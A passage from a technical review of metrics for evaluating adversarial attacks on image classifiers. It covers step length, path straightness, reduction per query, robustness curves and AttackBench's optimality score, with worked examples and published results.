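| 10 | 100.0% | 7.21 | 0.721 |
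| 100 | 100.0% | 1.97 | 0.0197 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 1.06 | 0.00106 |

From the first row to the last, the distance fell by a factor of about 7 and the distance per step by a factor of 680, mostly because the number of steps increased a hundredfold. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps reduced the distance by a little less than half. The score of 0.00106 doesn't show whether that reduction was worth 900 more steps, which depends on whether people can see a change of 1.97, or about 1.3 levels per value if spread evenly.

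Averaging distance per step over images can rank a slower attack above a faster one. Suppose the threshold is 8 levels and one attack reaches it after 10 steps on one image and 1,000 on another. Its scores are 0.8 and 0.008, with a mean of 0.404. A second attack needs 20 steps on each image, so its mean is 0.4. The first attack has the higher mean, even though it took 1,010 steps in total and the second took only 40. This happens because the score is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so the images on which an attack was fast dominate the mean.

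### Path length and straightness

The perturbation that an attack has added by the end of a run is the sum of all its steps. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths:

‖x⁽ᵀ⁾ − x⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ ‖x⁽¹⁾ − x⁽⁰⁾‖ + … + ‖x⁽ᵀ⁾ − x⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾‖

The right-hand side is the length of the path. Dividing the left-hand side by it gives the path's straightness, a number between 0 and 1. In L2, the straightness is 1 if every step points the same way, and in any norm it is 0 if the attack ends where it began. For an attack that starts at the original image, the left-hand side is the final distance, and so

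final distance per step = straightness × mean step length

A low final distance per step can therefore come from short steps, a crooked path or both. If PGD starts at a random point, the equation holds only if the distance is measured from that point.

One cause of low straightness is the projection that keeps the image within the budget. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran PGD for 250 steps of length 0.3 with an L2 budget of 7. An attack that moved straight outwards from the original would reach the edge of the budget at its 24th step, and the other 226 steps could only move the image around within the budget. The steps add up to 75 before projection, so the final distance is at most 9.3% of that total. Projection also shortens some of the steps, so the image's actual path is shorter than 75 and its straightness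 is higher. Anyone reporting straightness should therefore state whether they measured the step lengths before or after projection.

Reversals also lower straightness. Suppose a sign-based attack takes ten steps of 1.6 levels, and one pixel value rises on eight steps and falls on two. The value moves 16 levels in total but ends only 9.6 from the original, so its straightness is 0.6. The L∞ norm can hide this. If just one pixel value never reverses, the L∞ distance is 16 levels, the same as the L∞ path length, so the straightness is 1 even if all the other values oscillated. L1 straightness reflects reversals better because, when every step moves each value by the same amount, it is the average of the individual values' straightness.

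An attack can have low straightness without wasting steps. Each step of the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* is at right angles to all the previous ones. After T steps of length ε, its L2 distance is at most √T · ε, while its path length is T · ε, so the straightness is 1/√T. A hundred steps of 0.2 give a path of 20 and a distance of 2, even though the attack has not undone any of its changes. If each step changes a different pixel value, the same path has a straightness of 1 in L1, 0.1 in L2 and 0.01 in L∞.

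Because of the square root, halving the step length also allows four times as many steps at the same L2 distance. Larger steps use fewer queries but leave a larger perturbation.

### Step length as a setting

An attack's mean step length usually reflects the step size its user chose, not how well the attack performed. In the L∞ version of PGD, the mean L∞ step length is equal or close to the chosen step size α for both easy and difficult images. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) treats "per step perturbation" as a setting that researchers have to select. Smaller steps let an attack follow the model's decision boundary more closely, but the paper found that reducing them beyond a certain point made the adversarial examples only marginally stronger.

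Many papers set the step length α to ε/T so that the T steps add up to exactly the budget ε. The budget and the number of steps then determine the step length. With this setting, a value that reverses direction even once can no longer reach the edge of the budget.

Smaller steps can even make an attack worse if it has to fool a model other than the one that supplied the gradients. Tao and colleagues generated images on ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception V3 with a budget of 16 levels. The success rate of I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without a random start, was 37.1% with two steps and 15.5% with twenty. They attribute the decline to overshooting and oscillation. Moving a value by α times the sign of its gradient is the same as multiplying the gradient by α/|g|, where |g| is the gradient's size. Near a peak of the loss, the gradient approaches zero, so this multiplier becomes very large,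 but it should shrink so that the attack can settle. Their method, published in 2026, uses decaying steps to prevent the multiplier from rising.

Overfitting to the first model might also explain part of the decline. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) suggested this after finding a similar pattern in targeted attacks. With a budget of 20 levels, the best step size was about 15, and with steps of 5 levels, many iterations did worse than a few. Both results are for attacks transferred to a different model. Mądry and colleagues found that more steps helped when the attacked model also supplied the gradients.

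Label-only attacks, such as SurFree by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, often set the step length relative to the remaining distance.

1. It starts at a misclassified image near the boundary. Write d for the distance from the original and u for the direction.
2. It picks a random direction v at right angles to u and to up to 100 earlier directions.
3. It tries an image at an angle θ from u towards v or away from it, at a distance of d · cos θ from the original. It starts with the largest angle and tries smaller ones if the model gives the right label.
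4. If one of these images is misclassified, a binary search looks for the largest angle that still works. If none is, the attack gives up on v and picks another direction.

A successful step at 30 degrees reduces the distance by 13.4%, which is 5.4 if the distance was 40 but only 0.54 if it was 4. The absolute reduction per step therefore falls during the run, even if the attack keeps finding equally good angles.

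Two attacks with the same step length can get different results because their steps go in different directions. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) modified the Boundary Attack to concentrate its sideways moves on regions where the current image differs most from the original, then rescaled each move to its previous length. They counted a targeted attack on Inception V3 as successful once its L2 distance fell below 25.89, which is about 13 levels per value if spread evenly. After 15,000 queries, the success rate was 44% with this change and 33% without it. It was 57% with smooth noise patterns instead of independent random values for each pixel, and 85% with both changes and gradients from a substitute model.

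### Reduction per step and reduction per query

For attacks that start far from the original, the reduction in distance does measure progress, but dividing it by the number of steps hides how many queries each step takes. Maho and colleagues examined three label-only attacks, HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA, that submit many slightly changed images to estimate a direction before each move. The best image so far doesn't change during these queries, so a plot of distance against the number of queries looks like a staircase, with long flat sections between sudden drops. The flat sections remained visible after averaging over 350 ImageNet photographs, because each attack made its estimates at the same points in every run.

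Earlier papers plotted distance against the number of iterations, which puts all the queries of a step at a single point on the horizontal axis and hides the flat sections. A step that uses 500 queries to reduce the distance by 10 then looks ten times as good as a step that uses 20 queries to reduce it by 1, although the second step reduces the distance two and a half times as much per query.

The length of the flat sections also depends partly on a setting. Maho and colleagues ran HopSkipJump with 10 and with 100 queries for its first estimate. According to them, using fewer queries gives a less accurate direction and a smaller reduction per step, but the steps come more quickly, so the overall speed hardly changes. The 100-query version would be clearly ahead on reduction per step, but that would mean almost nothing to an attacker trying to limit queries.

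SurFree uses no queries to estimate a direction. With the published settings, it makes up to six attempts to find an angle that works and up to ten queries for the binary search, so a step takes at most about 16. It reduced the distance much faster than the other attacks, especially in the first 750 queries. QEBA overtook it at around 3,750 queries and had a mean L2 distance of 2.09 after 10,000, compared with 2.72 for SurFree. The average reduction per query therefore depends on which part of the run is measured, and a paper should state which part it used.

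Maho and colleagues also tested an optional calculation that uses a third point on the boundary to find a better image. It could reduce the distance much more in a single step, but it needed two more binary searches, so the attack progressed more slowly per query. *Triangle Attack* (2021) reports a similar result for another label-only attack. Adding a binary search after every step to return the image to the boundary lowered the success rate within the query limit, and longer searches generally lowered it further.

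Reduction per query also has a weakness, because an attack already close to the original has little distance left to remove. The table uses median L2 distances for untargeted attacks from *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020). Boundary-ODS is a version of the Boundary Attack that uses four substitute models to choose its directions.

| | Boundary Attack | Boundary-ODS |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after 1,000 queries | 45.07 | 7.57 |
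| Distance after 5,000 queries | 11.46 | 0.98 |
| Distance after 10,000 queries | 4.30 | 0.57 |
| Reduction from 1,000 to 5,000 queries | 33.6 (75%) | 6.6 (87%) |
| Reduction from 5,000 to 10,000 queries | 7.2 (62%) | 0.4 (42%) |

Between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, the Boundary Attack removed five times as much distance per query as Boundary-ODS, even though it stayed much farther from the original. Percentage reductions correct this misleading comparison in the first interval but not in the second, probably because Boundary-ODS was approaching the smallest distance it could reach. Reports should therefore give the distances at the start and end of the interval alongside every reduction.

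### Finding stalls, oscillation and poor step sizes

These quantities are more useful for checking whether an attack is working properly than for ranking attacks. The simplest check, which can be done before the run, is to multiply the number of steps by the step size. If the attack starts at the original, the product must be at least as large as the budget, or the attack can't use all of it. With a random start, the product may have to be up to twice the budget, since a value can start at one edge of the allowed range and have to reach the other. For example, with a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2, a value that starts 8 levels below the original can end at most 6 above it.

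Very short moves during a run can be a sign that an attack has stalled. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) tracked the distance between successive images in APGD. The moves became shorter over the run, partly because APGD reduces its step size by design. But APGD also kept pushing the image out of the budget towards the same peak of the loss, and the projection returned it to nearly the same place. The paper's own attack, which explored more varied images, had a higher success rate. Since the moves of a successful attack also get shorter as it settles, researchers would have to check whether a restart or a different attack finds something better before concluding that an attack has stalled.

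An oscillating attack takes full-length steps but makes little net movement. To detect oscillation, Zou and colleagues measured the cosine between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they partly oppose each other. It was about 0.8 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and about −0.2 for one trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct guesses. The second classifier's gradients were also much smaller, but this didn't shorten the steps because L2 PGD scales every gradient to the same length.

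A rough calculation shows how much the cosine matters. Suppose the cosine c between neighbouring steps shrinks to c² for steps two apart, c³ for steps three apart, and so on. Without projection, T steps of length a would then typically move the image a distance of about

a · √(T · (1 + c) / (1 − c))

For 250 steps of 0.3, this distance is about 14 if c is 0.8 and 3.9 if c is −0.2. The first is twice the budget of 7, and the second falls short of it. Real gradients may not follow this pattern, but the calculation suggests why PGD had so much more trouble with the second classifier.

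PGD left that classifier with 55.8% accuracy and the ordinary one with 5.0%, but this gap is not evidence of much greater robustness. When Zou and colleagues attacked both with a form of APGD, the classifiers' accuracies were 16.7% and 15.4%. Images that PGD had made on the ordinary classifier also reduced the other one's accuracy to 8.3%, so adversarial examples existed within the budget and PGD had failed to find them when attacking that classifier directly. The low cosine was a sign that the attack needed a different step size or method.

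Low cosines also occur in models that resist attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compares two small classifiers of clothing images, trained to resist L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The mean cosine at the start of the attack was 0.76 for the first and 0.20 for the second. Their accuracy under attack was nearly the same at a budget of 0.1 (73.0% and 75.3%), but at 0.2 the classifier with the lower cosine was far more accurate (68.2% against 8.4%). A researcher who finds a low cosine therefore has to try other step sizes and attacks before deciding whether the attack is weak or the model is robust.

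## Comparing attacks over the whole range of distances

The two clothing classifiers looked almost equally robust at a budget of 0.1 and very different at 0.2. Comparing attacks at a single distance can mislead in the same way. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that an attack may do well at one value of ε and badly at others. A robustness curve shows the model's accuracy under attack at every distance budget. It starts at the accuracy on unmodified images and falls as the budget grows, and a stronger attack makes it fall sooner. Researchers can draw the curve from the smallest distance at which the attack fooled the model on each image.

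### Attacks whose curves cross

*Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines why correct experiments sometimes rank the same attacks in opposite orders. One example compares two gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum iterative attack (MIA). BIM is essentially PGD without a random start, and MIA also carries part of its earlier movement into each new step. In untargeted attacks, MIA succeeded more often at smaller L2 distances, but the curves crossed when both success rates were close to 100%, and BIM did better from there on. An experiment at a single distance would therefore favor MIA if that distance is before the crossing and BIM if it is after.

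Wu and colleagues found similar reversals among black-box attacks. They also surveyed how earlier papers had compared attacks. For twelve of the attacks, the papers plotted curves, but none of those papers had a standard way to measure which curve was better overall.

Researchers can also fix the accuracy and compare distances, but this has the same weakness. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues recombined the components of eight known attacks into 576 attacks and measured the L2 distance each needed to push a model's accuracy on handwritten digits below 1%. DeepFool and FAB lowered the accuracy steeply with almost no increase in distance, but never got it below 1%, so their required distance counted as infinite. They ranked behind dozens of attacks that did, although Sheatsley and colleagues judged both clearly superior from their accuracy curves.

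### Piecewise sampling and its area score

Wu and colleagues propose a procedure that turns a curve into a number.

1. The researcher chooses a range of distances. For handwritten digits, the paper uses L2 distances from 0 to 3.
2. The researcher divides the range into r parts, where r is the resolution. The paper tries 5, 10 and 20.
3. The researcher runs the attack with several settings and keeps the best result in each part.
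4. A curve connects the r points. It can consist of straight lines or be a polynomial of order d, with 5 as the default.
5. The area under the curve is the attack's score.

When the vertical axis shows the success rate, a larger area under the curve is better. For the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which start from misclassified images, the curve shows distance against queries, and a smaller area is better. Wu and colleagues compare attacks that vary in success, distance and queries by holding the L2 distance at about 3 and plotting success against queries.

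The score depends on the chosen range. Suppose MIA is ahead by 10 percentage points over a stretch of 0.5, and BIM is ahead by 1 point at every distance after that. The areas are equal if the range extends another 5 units, and MIA wins on any narrower range. On a small colour photograph, an L2 distance of 5 is plainly visible, since it changes each value by about 23 levels if spread evenly. The range for digits also covers many visible changes. Changing every value of a 784-pixel digit by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of 0.88, and more than two thirds of the range from 0 to 3 lies above this distance.

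A low resolution can hide real differences between attacks. Suppose one attack's success rate jumps from 0 to 100% at a distance of 1.3, and another's at 1.7. Dividing the range from 0 to 3 into five parts makes each part 0.6 wide. The best result in each part is at its upper end, where the attack may use the most distance, so both attacks show 0% at 1.2 and 100% at 1.8. They get the same area, although one needs 0.4 less distance. Twenty parts would separate them. Real curves are less steep, but the same error occurs on a smaller scale wherever a curve bends between two points.

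The polynomial can also produce impossible values. Wu and colleagues found that orders below 5 gave curves that went above 100% or below 0%. Order 5 avoided this in their tests, but nothing in the formula prevents it on other data. A polynomial of order 5 has six coefficients, so it needs at least six points, and the paper states that d must be less than r. Yet one of its examples fits order 5 to five points. Wu and colleagues admit that users have to try different orders to find the best one. Straight lines are safer, because a researcher who can pick the order after seeing the results may be able to decide which attack wins a close comparison.

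Keeping the best setting in each part of the range assumes that the attacker knows which setting suits each distance. Wu and colleagues justify this assumption by describing an attacker who prepares on a simulation of the target and uses smaller perturbations when security staff are watching. Like query-distance curves drawn this way, the score doesn't include the effort spent on tuning.

### AttackBench's optimality score

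AttackBench needs no sampling or fitted curve because it records a distance for every image. Cinà and colleagues calculate the score in six steps.

1. They run every attack on the same images and record the distance d of the closest misclassified image it finds within the cap on passes. The distance is zero if the model already misclassifies the original and infinite if the attack fails.
2. They draw each attack's robustness curve. The accuracy ρ(ε) is the share of images with d > ε, so ρ(0) is the model's accuracy without an attack.
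3. For each image, they take the smallest distance that any attack in the collection found, d*. These best distances give a curve of their own, which no attack's curve can fall below.
4. They set ε₀ to the smallest budget at which the best curve reaches zero. This is the largest d* of any image.
5. They measure the area under each curve from 0 to ε₀ and calculate

   score = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the best curve)

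6. They average the scores over several models.

Cinà and colleagues call the score for one model "local optimality" and its average over models "global optimality". A local score of 1 means the attack matched the best distance on every image, and 0 means it found nothing closer than ε₀. The areas themselves aren't comparable across models, because they also depend on each model's accuracy without an attack. A model that gets 60% of unmodified images right has a smaller area than one that gets 90% right, even if the attack needs the same distances on the images each model gets right.

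The formula is easier to understand one image at a time. The area under a robustness curve up to ε₀ equals the mean distance, with every distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The score is therefore

score = Σ(ε₀ − d) / Σ(ε₀ − d*)

where the sums cover the images that the model originally classifies correctly. Each image contributes the amount by which the attack's distance is below ε₀, and images that were already misclassified drop out.

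Sheatsley and colleagues had scored attacks in a similar way, but they compared each attack with the best attack at each budget instead of the best distance for each image. Suppose one attack finds distances of 1 and 3 on two images, and another finds 3 and 1. Their curves are identical, so both attacks look perfect when compared with the best attack at each budget. AttackBench compares them with the best distance for each image, which is 1 for both images, so its method shows that each attack needed three times that distance on one image.

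### Rankings of 102 implementations

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. The table gives the two best attacks for each norm, with scores as percentages.

| Norm | CIFAR-10: best | CIFAR-10: next | ImageNet: best | ImageNet: next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 99.8 | FMN, 87.5 |
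| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | APGD, 98.0 | PDPGD, 97.3 |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 | targeted APGD, 98.1 |
| L∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | targeted APGD, 99.2 | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2 |

σ-zero is a gradient attack designed for L0, and PDPGD is a minimum-distance attack that works with all four norms. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes and keeps the closest result. No attack reached 100, so combining attacks can still find closer images than any one of them. Most of the gaps between first and second place are too small to matter much, except in L0.

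Members of the benchmark's team had developed σ-zero, FMN and DDN. The cap on passes also matches the 1,000 steps common in their earlier papers, which may suit these attacks. But APGD and PDPGD, which come from other researchers, did just as well in several columns, and the code is public, so anyone can check the results.

The scores differ widely between models, which the average does not show. This table gives the L0 scores on the five CIFAR-10 models for σ-zero, FMN, PGD and VFGA, a fast attack that stops early.

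| CIFAR-10 model | σ-zero | FMN | VFGA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.2 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 51.0 |
| Certified defence | 99.3 | 84.5 | 94.3 | 86.9 |
| Adversarially trained, for unseen attacks | 99.2 | 83.4 | 74.2 | 42.6 |
| Obfuscated gradients | 96.7 | 92.8 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Adversarially trained, with augmented data | 99.8 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 61.8 |
| Average | 98.4 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 66.7 |

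σ-zero ranked first on every model, so its lead doesn't depend on which of them the benchmark includes. The order of the others does. VFGA was well ahead of FMN on the model with the certified defence and well behind it on the undefended one, and PGD's score ranged from 42.6 to 91.0.

Scores can also differ greatly between versions of the same attack. In L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, ART's version of APGD scored only about 26 because of its extra restarts, against 90.9 for the original code. ART's version still found a misclassified image for 98.8% of the test images, so it would have looked almost as good as the original if judged by success rate without a distance limit. In L∞ attacks on ImageNet, the original code for APGD did much worse than AdvLib's version (39.1 against 97.0). Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two use different losses by default. The original code uses cross-entropy, while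 AdvLib uses a loss that stays the same if all the model's class scores are multiplied by a constant.

The optimality score contains no measure of cost, apart from the cap on passes. In L1 attacks on ImageNet, APGD scored 0.7 points more than PDPGD but took 1,086 seconds instead of 339. Sheatsley and colleagues tried to include cost by plotting accuracy against a combined budget:

budget = distance + θ × computing time

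where θ sets how much a unit of time counts relative to a unit of distance. On handwritten digits, the ranking of L∞ attacks hardly changed for any θ from 0 to 2. For L0 attacks, the rankings that counted time had little in common with the ranking that ignored it. A weighted sum also lets an attack make up for a visible perturbation by being fast, so it isn't suitable for a comparison in which the change has to stay below a perceptibility threshold.

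### The score against a threshold

A high optimality score doesn't guarantee a high success rate at a particular threshold. For example, a model might correctly classify four images whose best known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Attack A matches the best known distance on two images and finds no adversarial example within distance 4 on the other two. Attack B succeeds on all four, but on two of them it needs slightly more than the best known distance.

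| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area up to 4 | Optimality | Success at a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | fails | fails | 2.75 | 0.83 | 50% |
| Attack B | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3 | 4 | 2.60 | 0.93 | 25% |

B has the higher score because it succeeds on image 3, which adds 1 to its sum and nothing to A's. B loses only 0.4 by using too much distance on the first two images. But if people start to notice changes at a distance of 2, no known method can attack image 3 invisibly, and A succeeds on twice as many images as B.

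Which attack is better depends on the purpose. Someone testing a defence would probably prefer B, because A would give the false impression that two of the images are safe at any budget up to 4. An attacker who has to stay unnoticed would prefer A, but A's advantage depends on the exact threshold, and at 2.3 both attacks succeed on half the images. If B needed 10% to 20% more distance than A on thousands of images with many different distances, A would have a steadier lead at low thresholds.

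Something similar may have happened in the L0 results. On the adversarially trained model with augmented data, FMN and VFGA had almost the same score (78.4 and 78.2), but FMN found a misclassified image for every test image and VFGA for only 88.8%. With nearly equal areas, their curves almost certainly cross, so each attack would be better at some thresholds.

The score also depends on the hardest image, because its best distance determines ε₀. If image 4 had a best distance of 40 instead of 4, and B still matched it, B's score would rise from 0.93 to 0.996 and A's would fall from 0.83 to 0.68. With such a wide range, the extra distance B needs on the first two images barely affects the score, which mostly reflects how many images an attack solves at all. One unusually robust image in a test set of thousands could make several reliable attacks look almost equally good.

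### Cutting the area off at the threshold

One way to adapt the score is to replace ε₀ with the perceptibility threshold, so that larger distances, where the changes are visible, no longer affect it. With a cut-off at 2, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.8, which agrees with their success rates at that threshold.

However, the area below the threshold still depends on differences that people can't see. Suppose the threshold is 2 and attack C finds a distance of 0.5 on one of four images and fails on the rest, while attack D finds a distance of 1.8 on three of them, including the one that C solved. C's distance is 1.5 below the threshold, and D's three distances are each 0.2 below it, for a total of 0.6. If the best distances come from these two attacks, C scores 0.79 and D scores 0.32, although D fools the model with invisible changes on three times as many images. An image solved at exactly the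 threshold adds nothing to the score. The shortened area therefore can't replace the success rate at the threshold.

Cutting off the area also removes useful information about larger distances. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attack's results at larger budgets can show whether a faulty implementation is making it fail. A working attack on an ordinary classifier should succeed on practically every image if the budget is large enough. If it doesn't, its low success rate at the threshold may be poor evidence about the method. In an earlier version of their paper, they also argue that testing at one popular budget encourages researchers to design attacks that do well only there. This objection applies more to 8/255 than to a threshold measured with observers.

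A better adaptation is to average the success rate over the distances where the threshold plausibly lies. Wu and colleagues' method allows a range that starts above zero, although their examples for gradient attacks start at zero. If a study of observers puts the threshold between 1.5 and 2.5, A's average success rate over that interval is 37.5% and B's is 32.5%. A is still ahead, but by much less than at exactly 2. This average accounts for uncertainty about the threshold, and reducing a distance from 1.4 to 0.5 doesn't change it. If the threshold varies between images, researchers can first divide each distance by the threshold for that image, so that 1 marks the threshold for every image.

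### Dependence on the attacks in the collection

The best known distances are not necessarily the smallest possible ones. Sheatsley and colleagues say their score measures attacks relative to the others considered, not against a proven worst case. AttackBench's scores are also relative, and the number of implementations compared varies greatly between norms. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues ran 42 implementations for L2 but only six for L0, including σ-zero. σ-zero's score of 98.4 means that the other five rarely found a closer adversarial example, but not that σ-zero comes nearer to the true minimum in L0 than DDN, which scored 92.9, does in L2.

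Adding a new attack doesn't require running the old ones again, but it can change their scores. If the new attack finds closer images without changing ε₀, the denominator grows and every other attack's score on that model falls by the same percentage. This keeps their order on that model the same but can change the order of their averages. Suppose attack P scores 0.90 and 0.50 on two models, and attack Q scores 0.60 and 0.78. P's average is 0.70 and Q's is 0.69. If the new attack makes the denominator on the first model 20% larger, P's average falls to 0.63 and Q's to 0.64.

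If a new attack also lowers ε₀, the ranking can change even on a single model. In the four-image example, suppose a new attack E finds distances of 2.2 on image 3 and 2.5 on image 4. The largest best distance falls from 4 to 2.5. A's score rises from 0.83 to 0.87 and B's falls from 0.93 to 0.70, although neither attack has changed. B loses its lead because its successes at distances of 3 and 4 are now outside the range. Papers that quote an optimality score should therefore state which attacks were in the collection and when the authors calculated the score.

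The published collection seems to have changed little since April 2025, when Cinà and colleagues published their paper and promised a continuously updated leaderboard. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, from July 2025, still reports on 102 attack implementations and nine models, with σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the leaders. On the benchmark's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor also give the original figures of 20 attacks and 102 implementations. The scores above therefore compare attacks published up to 2024, and a newer attack could lower any of them.
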